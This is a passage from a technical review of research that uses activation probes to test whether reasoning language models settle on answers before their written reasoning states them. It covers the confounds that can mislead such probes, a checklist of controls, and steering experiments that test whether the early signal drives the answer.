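Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux comparison on four smaller models, all Qwen 2.5 models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The best probe's average accuracy rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion. It was 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and monitor, especially in the first half of the reasoning. The same question is harder for a smaller model, so the model has more to work out as it writes. Lanham and colleagues found a similar trend in 2023 when they removed the reasoning.

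The trend is less certain than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 differs from the other four models in architecture and training as well as size. Most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed completely, which Boppana and colleagues think may reflect unstable training. Oddly, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, perhaps because a sudden demand for an answer made them choose whichever option they were discussing.

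### Backtracking and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If they did this just as often when the probe was already confident, the doubt would not reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses had 2.0 such steps per 100 when the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 per 100 otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

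So expressions of doubt are some evidence of whether the model is uncertain. Boppana and colleagues write that these expressions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a difference of about two to one is much weaker than that.

A single expression of doubt doesn't reliably show when the model switches answers, though the two sometimes coincide. On a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards an option that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction switched along with the answer in the text.

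Across many responses, reconsideration did not consistently occur near large shifts in the probe's reading. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. The results for GPT-OSS depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to locate the point where a model commits to an answer, and found that words such as "wait" were about as common after that point as before it.

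### Stopping when the probe is confident

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to stop the model. The paper reports that this saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. The summary gives the results for one rule, which stops the model as soon as the probe reaches 95% confidence and takes the option the probe rates most likely as the answer.

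| Model and questions | Tokens saved (%) | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4 | 100.8 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1 | 98.2 |

The saving on GPQA-Diamond is more informative. The questions are hard and the early reasoning seems to contribute to the answer, yet the last third of DeepSeek-R1's text could be cut without reducing accuracy. A response can therefore change from real reasoning to justification partway through, which can't be seen in an average over the whole response.

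However, the small losses on MMLU-Redux came from a few easy questions where further reasoning would have corrected an answer that the probe predicted with high confidence. The rule also requires a fixed set of options, because the probe can't generate answers.

### Tasks where the answer appears only at the end

Xu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They call language models "myopic" because the activations mostly support the next step and contain little information about where the reasoning will end.

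Their probe, called Tele-Lens, reads one token at a time. It squeezes the activation vector *x* down to 256 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result to its original size, and passes it through the model's own output layer, *L*:

*P* = softmax(GeLU(*xA*) *B L*)

Here *A* and *B* are matrices the probe learns, GeLU is the non-linear function, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the final answer, the probe predicts one of 20 tokens that cover the possible answers to all 12 tasks. The researchers also trained versions to predict the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

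The tasks fall into three groups: puzzles that need an explicit procedure, mathematics and logic problems, and questions that rely on knowledge or reading. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model writes much shorter and more regular reasoning, so they treat it as an upper limit on how far ahead a model can plan.

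The results are clearest for the parity task, in which the model counts how often a digit appears in a string and answers whether the total is even or odd. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the final answer just after the model counted each of the last three digits, and the highest probability it assigned once the count was complete.

| Digits left to count | 2 | 1 | 0 | Highest after the count |
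|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With one digit left to count, the probe was still guessing. It became nearly certain only once the model had counted the last one.

Even at a reading of 0.51, the activations presumably held a running count, but that count is little help in predicting the final parity when the target digit is common. In one of the paper's examples, the target digit makes up 18 of the 41 digits, so each remaining digit is almost as likely to flip the parity as to leave it unchanged.

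In the cycle task, the model gets a list of arrows between numbered points and must say whether a path leads from one point to another. Again, the reading stayed flat until the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On common-sense questions and MMLU, the probe's accuracy did jump in the first few tokens. But the probe was less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked directly, so Xu and colleagues call this a coarse signal, a "gist" that the model gets by matching patterns.

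The results for the other two predictions were consistent with this. For the next two positions, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time, but accuracy fell steadily after that, except on puzzles where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Predictions of the total length were mostly poor. They looked good on parity only because longer strings take longer to count and the string's length is available from the input. They failed on the cycle task, where the total length depends on a path the model has not yet traced.

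### How far difficulty explains the disagreement

Ordering the tasks by how well a model does without reasoning removes much of the conflict. The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

| Task | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 45.4 | 96.6 | 50 |
| Parity | 46.8 | 80.9 | 50 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 63.8 | 20 |
| Common sense | 77.6 | 82.3 | 20 |
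| MMLU | 78.8 | 91.4 | 25 |

The two papers' findings are compatible. On cycle and parity, the model does no better than chance without reasoning, and its answer can't be read until the end. On MMLU, the model can usually answer correctly without reasoning, and both groups found an early signal of the answer. GPQA falls in between, and Boppana and colleagues found that its answers emerge gradually.

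The two studies still differ on how strong the early signal is on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues often found a confident answer in DeepSeek-R1 before it had written a word, while Xu and colleagues found only a vague cue in Qwen3-32B. Model size may explain part of the difference, but probe design may explain more. Tele-Lens reads one token at a time, and in DeepSeek-R1 a linear single-token probe missed nearly everything the attention probe found. Tele-Lens is more flexible than that linear probe, so it may miss less. Running an attention probe on Qwen3-32B's responses would show how much Tele-Lens misses.

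Better probes are unlikely to change the results on parity and cycle. When Qwen3-32B answers directly, it can draw on the activations of every token at every layer, but it still does no better than guessing.

The papers also use different standards. Xu and colleagues test whether the model has a precise plan for its reasoning, and they count an early signal as weak if it is less accurate than a direct answer. Post-hoc rationalization requires no such plan. A model can choose option B because it looks familiar, then write a page supporting it without having planned even the next paragraph. If that early choice never changes, the answer was settled, however crude its origin. Evidence that models plan only a few words ahead therefore suggests that they don't work out their arguments in advance, but they could still start from a conclusion.

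### Nine models compared step by step

In the ICML paper *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a model's text and its activations match. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems.

They used the logit lens instead of training a probe. It passes the activations from a middle layer through the model's output layer as if they came from the last layer. At the end of each reasoning step, they measured the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Agreement is the share of steps where both tests give the same result. For example, if the probability rises above 0.3 at step 2 of 6 and stays there, and the answer appears in the text at step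 5, the tests disagree at steps 2, 3 and 4, and agreement is 50%.

Average agreement was 61.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that models often commit to an answer before their text reaches it, but the figure can't support that by itself, because it doesn't show whether the internal signal or the written answer came first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer tended to appear in the text before the internal signal rose, which is the reverse of what Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions.

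Both tests also check for the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer immediately and never mentions the correct one, both tests return "not yet" at every step, so they agree perfectly. If the model lists the correct answer among several possibilities, the text test counts the model as having reached it.

The MMLU-Pro scores suggest that these problems are serious. Four models scored about 0.9, and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the scores were 0.90 at 7 billion parameters, 0.19 at 14 billion and 0.90 at 32 billion. A real property of the models is unlikely to vary with size in this way, so the scores probably depend on how the answer token and the text check happen to work for each model.

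In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5 14B had to find the smallest value of an expression, and wrote an inequality proving that this value is at least 16. The logit-lens probability of "16" was still 0.00 at that step. It reached 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16. The logit lens may therefore detect that the model is about to write the answer, a confound that affects many probes, and miss the point at which the model worked it out.

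Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the mismatches between the text and the signal as "confabulated" steps, meaning that the signal barely moves. These steps need not contain an invented premise. Li and colleagues interpret most of them as text written after the model has settled on an answer. But the signal also barely moves when it is stuck near zero, and an estimated 85% of these steps came from responses in which the signal never led the text by two steps or more. In a sample of 314 responses, the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is weak evidence because the steps were chosen for their flat signal.

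They also report that agreement was lowest where reasoning helped most, with a correlation of −0.42. That result depends on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about links between made-up categories, and without it the correlation is +0.09. On ProsQA, the signal often indicated that the model had committed to an answer near the start of its reasoning, but the models got almost nothing right without reasoning, so they probably didn't have the answer that early.

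The paper's tests on the text are more convincing. Li and colleagues cut 2,088 responses at a "confabulated" step, chosen for its high answer probability, and made the model answer from there. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same response at a random step. Some of that advantage must come from position, because a random cut can fall before the model has worked anything out. The advantage shrank to 2.8 points when they compared the cut with one made one or two steps away. In that comparison, it was 8.0 points on logical deduction and close to zero on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond.

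In another test, they kept the full response but replaced the words at one of these steps with words from a different response. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 2.0 points when they replaced the words at a nearby step. The model hardly used the text that the signal picked out, whatever the signal measures.

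## What a successful probe may be reading instead of a decision

A probe can predict a model's answer from anything in the activations that correlates with that answer. This could be an early decision, but it could also be the correct answer, a cue in the question or the next word of the reasoning. Any of these other signals can produce a high score even if the model has made no decision. Controls can detect most of these confounds.

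### The correct answer

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and yes is correct for half of them. It gets 88 right and makes six mistakes in each direction, so it says yes 50 times and no 50 times. Now take a probe that detects the correct answer every time, whatever the model says. It scores 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no. To find its AUC against the model's answers, we compare each yes with each no, which makes 2,500 pairs:

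| The model's yes | The model's no | Pairs | Probe's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,936 | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | 264 | Tie |
| Wrong | Right | 264 | Tie |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36 | Reversed |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is (1,936 + 264) / 2,500 = 0.88, the same as the model's accuracy. A probe that reads only the truth can therefore look like a good probe of the model's answer.

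A probe with graded scores can do better. Suppose it scores doubtful yeses lower than obvious ones, and the model's mistakes all fall on the most doubtful questions. The ties can then become correct rankings, but the 36 reversed pairs stay reversed, because the probe still scores every true yes above every true no. If *e* is the model's error rate, the limit for any such probe is:

AUC ≤ 1 − *e*²

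For a model that is right 88% of the time, this is 0.986. The table applies both limits to the probes that Cox and colleagues trained on activations from before the reasoning, using each model's accuracy with reasoning.

| Task | Probes above the simple limit | Probes above the graded limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Social norms | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sports | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
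| Logical deduction | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

On anachronisms and social norms, the probes seem to track the models' own answers, including the wrong ones. The clearest case is Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which answered 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly. A probe that only detected the truth could score at most 0.89 on that task, but the actual probe scored 0.988. On sports, accurately detecting how plausible each sentence is would be enough to explain the results. On logical deduction, three of the five probes scored lower than a simple truth detector would have.

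Both limits assume that yes and no are correct equally often and that the model errs equally in both directions. If all 12 mistakes in the example were yes answers, the simple limit would rise to 0.90 and the graded limit to 1. The accuracy and the AUC must also cover the same responses. Some responses in these experiments had no readable answer, and if the accuracy figures count those as mistakes, the true limits are higher.

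A more direct test, which needs no such assumptions, is to score the probe only on questions the model gets wrong. Questions it gets right can't distinguish an answer probe from a truth detector, because the model's answer is also the true one. On yes-or-no questions it gets wrong, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so a perfect answer probe predicts the model's answer with an AUC of 1 and a perfect truth detector with an AUC of 0. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, report a similar test of Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, their probe picked the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

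Activations can also contain both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B to add three-digit numbers and chose 800 sums so that the model got about half wrong. Just before the model wrote its result, one set of probes read the first digit it was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Another set read the correct first digit more than 90% of the time. Finding the correct answer in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model's own answer is missing from them.

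### A cue in the question

The test on wrong answers doesn't show whether a probe is reading the model's decision or a surface cue that drives it. If a model calls every sentence with an unfamiliar phrase implausible, a probe that detects unfamiliar phrases will predict both the model's mistakes and its correct answers.

Cox and colleagues accept something close to this. They converted their probe directions into words and found general concepts, such as "impossible" on the anachronism task, instead of answer labels. They argue that such a concept counts as a pre-committed answer if an observer can infer from it what the model will say. That is a reasonable definition of a predictable answer, but the model may not have decided yet, because it can register that something sounds impossible and still go on to consider whether it is.

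The usual control is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the question's text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested four such baselines on 784 factual questions, using the question's words, simple numerical features of the text, subject area and expected difficulty. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B that predicted whether the answer would be correct beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points, which was within the noise.

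A second probe predicted whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. It beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but its margin on Llama 3.2 3B was too small to be reliable. In two models, then, the probe detected information about the choice to refuse that the question's features did not provide. But the models answered without reasoning first, so the probe may have been detecting the opening words of a refusal.

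Another version of this control uses requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text.

If a text baseline matches the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model decided early. The model may still have decided early, based on the same cue that the baseline uses.

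Researchers can also try to remove the cue from the activations, but this can remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. After the researchers subtracted the part of the activations they could predict from the source dataset, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is chance. However, each type of question came from its own dataset, so subtracting the dataset's effect also subtracts any linear trace of the reasoning type. Researchers can't separate the two effects with this common design, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model treats all three types alike.

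Testing the probe on a different dataset is a less demanding check. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, so a cue specific to one dataset can't explain their success, but they performed poorly on mathematics. In Kazei's experiments, only Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its margin on new datasets. Transfer can't rule out a cue that the datasets share, such as how famous the people in the questions are.

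### The question or this particular response

Once the reasoning has started, a probe can pick up what is happening in this response, or it can go on reading the question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two for probes that predict whether a response will be correct. The AUC over all responses is a weighted average:

AUC = *λ* × AUC(within) + (1 − *λ*) × AUC(between)

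*λ* is the share of compared pairs in which both responses answer the same question. A predictor that reads only the question gives both responses in such a pair the same score, so its AUC within questions is exactly 0.5. If a study records only one response per question, *λ* is 0, and we can't tell from even a very high AUC whether the predictor detects anything about the individual response beyond its question.

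A probe can score much higher across questions than among responses to the same question. Bulut reconstructed a published early probe and got an AUC of 0.849 across questions after four tokens of reasoning, but only 0.496, about chance, within questions. A separate estimate of each question's difficulty, which used no activations or reasoning text, reached an AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1.

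The same argument applies to probes that predict the answer itself. Before the reasoning starts, such a probe can only detect properties of the question. To show that the model committed to an answer at some point during a response, researchers need several responses to the same question that end in different answers.

### Common answers and option order

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used probes to predict the digits of a sum before the model had written them. The probes were right 19–23% of the time, about twice the 10% expected from picking digits at random, but always guessing the most common digit in each column would have been right 25.2% of the time.

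The problem is worse when one outcome is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a token's activations into a new run will produce the correct answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, copying worked for only 17% of tokens, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore reported AUC.

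A probe can get a high AUC by recognizing only the type of question, even though a constant guess gets just 0.5. Suppose half the questions are about sports and half about history, and a model answers yes to 90% of the sports questions and 10% of the history questions. A probe that only tells sports from history has an AUC of 0.9. Calculating the AUC separately for each type of question exposes this.

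Option letters cause a similar problem, because a probe may be reading the model's preference for the letter A. Cox and colleagues randomized the order of the options, and researchers can also shuffle the options of a single question and run it again. The probe's prediction should move to the new letter if it reflects the model's view of the content, and stay on the same letter if it reflects a letter preference.

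Models also tend to discuss options in order from A to D, which makes the next letter easy to guess. Han and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B followed this order and often stated its conclusion without naming a letter. They abandoned the experiment before training any probes, because the letters in the text didn't show what the model was choosing.

### What the probe has learned to do by itself

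A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training labels even if the activations hold only the raw materials. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced control tasks to measure this. Their main example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control version, each word gets a random label and keeps it everywhere, so "cat" might always have label 7. The activations contain no such label, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which one. They then define:

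selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that is right 97% of the time on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Probes were also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but much more selective on its second, so where the information seemed to be depended on whether accuracy or selectivity was used to compare the layers.

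Some researchers dispute the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but always has the same label in the control task. The control task therefore rewards pure memorization, which the real task does not. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted given the activations, which accounts for both the final accuracy and the effort of extracting the labels.

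*Cosine Misleads* (2026) adapts control tasks to answer probes by giving each question a fixed random letter from A to D. Unlike words, questions normally don't recur between training and test, so even a very powerful probe should fail this control. The random labels that Boppana and colleagues used have the same weakness.

Accuracy on new questions is the better guide to whether a probe has memorized its training questions. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's final answer to a puzzle before the model began reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.0% with the smallest probe to 95.9% with the largest, which had 6.3 million parameters. On new questions, accuracy stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected from guessing.

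A probe that computes the answer itself is a different problem, because it also works on new questions. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tested for this in their addition experiment. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly, but only probes on much deeper layers could read the result. Probes that were doing the addition themselves should have succeeded at layer 5 too. The researchers cautiously conclude that the deeper layers hold partial information about the result, which the probe refines.

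Another check is to compare the probe with the model's own forced answers. The result was reassuring for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues found that when the two disagreed, the probe was right more often.

Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing, as Han and colleagues summarize it, treats decodability, selectivity and causal relevance as separate properties. A probe may succeed because it has enough capacity to compute the answer itself. Even if the information is in the activations, the model's behaviour may not depend on it.

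### The candidate the model is about to mention

When a model weighs several candidate answers, it writes their names. Just before each name, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it. If that candidate is also the final answer, a probe can score well by predicting the next word from those activations.

Han and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which no surface feature distinguishes the correct candidate from the others. The model wrote out its reasoning and was right 98.7% of the time. Sixteen tokens before the model named its answer in the conclusion, a probe identified that answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the name and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after.

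To separate the two readings, they trained two probes of the same design at the same positions. One predicted the candidate the model would mention next, and the other predicted its final answer. They used the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, and only if the model had not yet named the right one, so the two targets always differed. Each probe scores candidate *k* by:

*sₖ* = (*Ux*) · (*Vaₖ*)

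Here *x* is the activation vector at that token, *aₖ* is the model's vector for the candidate's name, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

| Model and task | Responses | Next mention (%) | Chance (%) | Final answer (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
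| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 70.5 | 21.1 | 16.6 | 17.3 |

Chance is higher for the next mention because the next mention is never the correct candidate, so a probe that learned only to rule out the correct candidate would have one fewer candidate to choose from. After subtracting chance from both, the next mention leads by about 70 points in the first row. The third row is weaker evidence because it includes positions where the model had already named the answer. The stricter condition was met by 61 responses, fewer than the 150 the researchers had required in advance.

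The result also appears in layers before the last one, which produces the next-token prediction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe could read neither the next mention nor the final answer at layer 16. From layer 20 onwards, it read the next mention correctly at least 90% of the time but stayed near chance on the final answer.

#### Could the probe have missed the answer?

Han and colleagues tested whether their probe could detect a final answer by adding the vector for the correct candidate to the activations and retraining the probe. With the vector at full strength, the probe read the answer correctly 97.5% of the time. At a tenth of that strength the figure was 31.7%, and at about a thirtieth it was 24.9%, still above the 22.1% without the added vector. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore be very weak. But the model could represent its answer in some other form, which this test would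 miss.

They also found nothing before the reasoning began. At the end of a DecisionDepth prompt, the probe was right 17.8% of the time, against 18.0% for guessing. That fits the other evidence on multi-step problems. More surprisingly, Qwen3.5-4B gave a similar result on MMLU exam questions, where the probe scored 26.6% against 25% for guessing. When a signal was planted at a tenth of full strength, the same probe found it 88.2% of the time. Boppana and colleagues used a probe that reads every token and found strong early signals in larger models on questions of this kind, so the MMLU result may be due to the probe, the position it read or the model.

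#### A case where the final answer wins

In a follow-up, Han and colleagues got the opposite result. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and used attention probes that read all the reasoning so far to predict either the model's final answer or the next letter it would mention within 64 tokens. Where the two differed, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points, and the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0.

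The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option, beating the baseline by 40.2 points. Copying the most recently mentioned letter gave a lead of only 17.5 points, so the probe wasn't just repeating the text. The two leads are not fully comparable because a response has one final answer but many next mentions, which makes the final answer easier to predict.

The researchers can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed at once. They tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks with the attention probe. On DecisionDepth, the next-mention probes didn't train reliably for either model, so there are no results to compare. Qwen3.5-4B gave results on MMLU, where the final answer again led, by 35.6 points at layer 19. This suggests that the model alone doesn't explain the reversal,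 but the run failed one of its planned training checks, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

Another comparison, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Redux, failed for a different reason. The probes correctly predicted the next option 79.4% of the time and the final one 30.3%, much as on the puzzles. But when the researchers shuffled the training labels for the next option, the probe still scored 42.6%, well above the one-third expected by chance, probably because the model discusses options in order. They therefore don't count this result as support.

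#### Swapping the activations

Han and colleagues also tested whether the next-mention signal affects what the model writes. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, they replaced the activations just before the model named one wrong candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases. Activations from a random position had this effect in 8.6% of cases, and random noise of the same size in 0.3%.

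The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases with the swap and 0.3% without it. This fits the idea that a model can mention a candidate without becoming more likely to choose it. The researchers say the swap itself is unsurprising, because activations just before a name must contain what produces that name. They also tried steering the model with the probe. Steering at the answer itself should have worked if steering worked anywhere, but it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the steering results.

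Which candidate the model is about to name is therefore a serious confound for probes placed inside reasoning that compares candidates by name. It matters much less at the colon that ends the football prompt, where the next word is probably the same whichever answer the model later gives. It also can't explain a probe that keeps predicting one answer while the model discusses the others, as the Qwen3-8B probe often did.

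### Readable information that the model does not yet favour

A probe may read real information about an answer at a point where the model would output something else if stopped. Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* directly compares what a probe reads with what the model outputs when stopped during addition. The study uses three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after supervised training, preference training, and reinforcement learning.

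Adding long numbers by hand involves carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71% accuracy in the first version and 74% in the last, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, their accuracy was only at or slightly above that baseline.

Dalton also forced answers after each step of the reasoning. On 100 short problems, the first and last versions were right 99% and 98% of the time with no reasoning. Accuracy fell to 17–22% after two-thirds of a written solution, then recovered to 89–96% once the solution was complete.

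On 77 harder problems, Dalton counted an answer as committed once it was correct and stayed correct at every later step. Halfway through the reasoning, between 0% and 18.8% of responses met this test, depending on which version wrote the reasoning and which version continued it. Four-fifths of the way through, the range was 0% to 44.4%, and by the end it was 40.0% to 84.4%.

So the models could often produce the right answer at the start, but less often later in the reasoning. Forcing an answer partway through may itself cause some of this drop. If the text has just worked out the tens column, a request for the answer may elicit that column's result, even if the model could still recover the whole sum. Dalton makes this point and doesn't claim that the model has lost the answer.

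The comparison with the probes is also indirect, because a carry is only one input to the answer, and the probes for the result's digits did no better than guessing the most common digit. The study shows that a probe can read intermediate information even when the answer is unstable, but not that a probe can read the whole answer while the model favours a different one.

Dalton also could not make the model use a different carry. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had almost no effect on which answer the model preferred. A more flexible method, which learned what part of the activations to swap between problems, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the first version and 12.5% for the last. Both methods may have failed because the carry is spread over many tokens or layers, so the results don't show that the model doesn't use it.

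### When the probe finds nothing

A probe can also fail because it expects the information in the wrong form. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan first tried to read the leading digit with a simple linear formula, digit = *w* · *x* + *b*. This failed at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The formula requires the digits to lie in order along a line, but in this model they form something closer to a circle, with 9 next to 0. A probe that measures the angle on that circle works much better:

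*θ* = atan2(*w*₁ · *x*, *w*₂ · *x*), digit = 10*θ* / 2*π*

An angle of 108 degrees, for example, gives the digit 3. This probe reached about 92% on the same activations, and so did a logistic probe that learned a separate direction for each digit. A researcher who used only the first probe might have concluded that the model had not yet computed the digit.

A probe's training can also fail. When Han and colleagues tried to run the attention probe on DecisionDepth with Qwen3-8B, some next-mention probes finished training with a higher error on their training data than they started with. The simpler probe had read the same kind of information in Qwen3.5-4B almost perfectly. Han and colleagues treated the increase in error as a failure of the probe and did not calculate its accuracy.

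Planting a known signal helps with both problems, because if a probe can't find the planted signal, its failure to find another signal isn't evidence that the other is absent. But success shows only that the probe can find signals of the planted form. A model may represent its own signals quite differently, as with the circle of digits.

### A checklist for claims of early commitment

These checks apply to any study that uses a probe to argue that a model settled on its answer early. Passing them all still doesn't show that the early signal causes the answer.

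1. Score the probe on questions the model gets wrong, and check that it follows the model's answer and not the correct one.
2. Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels, and see how much the probe adds.
3. Compare accuracy with always guessing the most common answer, and shuffle the options.
4. Keep all the tokens from one question on the same side of the split between training and test.
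5. For a probe inside the reasoning, train a second one to predict the next candidate the model will mention, and compare several responses to the same question.
6. Force an answer at the same point, in more than one wording, and check whether it stays the same as the reasoning continues.
7. If the probe finds nothing, check that it trained properly, that it can find a planted signal, and that a different type of probe fails too.

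## Changing the early signal to see whether the answer follows

To find out whether an early signal affects the answer, a researcher has to change it and let the model continue. Often the change has no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes reasoning failures on medical questions that could be detected from the model's activations but not corrected by adding a fixed vector to them. Likewise, when researchers steered the log-odds measure of commitment on simple sums, none of the model's written verdicts changed.

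The two largest steering studies of early answers both use the same edit:

*x* → *x* + *αw*

Here *w* is the average activation vector before a yes minus the average before a no, so a strength of *α* = 1 moves the average "no" activation exactly to the average "yes" activation. In the two-number example used earlier to build a probe, adding *w* once to the "no" average of (1, 4) gives the "yes" average of (3, 2). The studies used strengths from 2 to 30, so they pushed the model much further than the usual difference between the two kinds of question. Some of the extra strength may only compensate for information that the edit doesn't change. But a flip at *α* = 12 shows the effect of a push that large, and the model's own signal may have less effect.

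### Pushing yes-or-no answers

Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the wrong answer by adding the vector at every token after the prompt, at the layer where the probe had worked best. They raised the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. As a control, they drew a new random vector for each question, perpendicular to *w* and of the same length.

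Steering along the probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers. It flipped more than steering along random vectors did for all five models on all four tasks, by the widest margin in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The margin was wider in those two because the random vectors flipped fewer answers, while the probe's direction flipped no more than it did in the other models.

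The random vectors also flipped many answers, and their flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%, as it would if the model were guessing between yes and no. Half of such guesses would differ from the original answer, so a flip rate of 30% could mean that 60% of the responses had become guesses. Guessing alone cannot raise the rate above 50%. A rate well above that requires something that favours the opposite answer, so it is better evidence for the probe's direction than a small lead over the random vectors.

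The control slightly favors the random vectors, because Cox and colleagues tested them on questions the model had answered incorrectly as well as ones it had answered correctly, and wrong answers are probably easier to flip. But strong pushes often left no readable answer, so most runs ended before reaching a strength of 20, and the flip rates cover only the readable responses.

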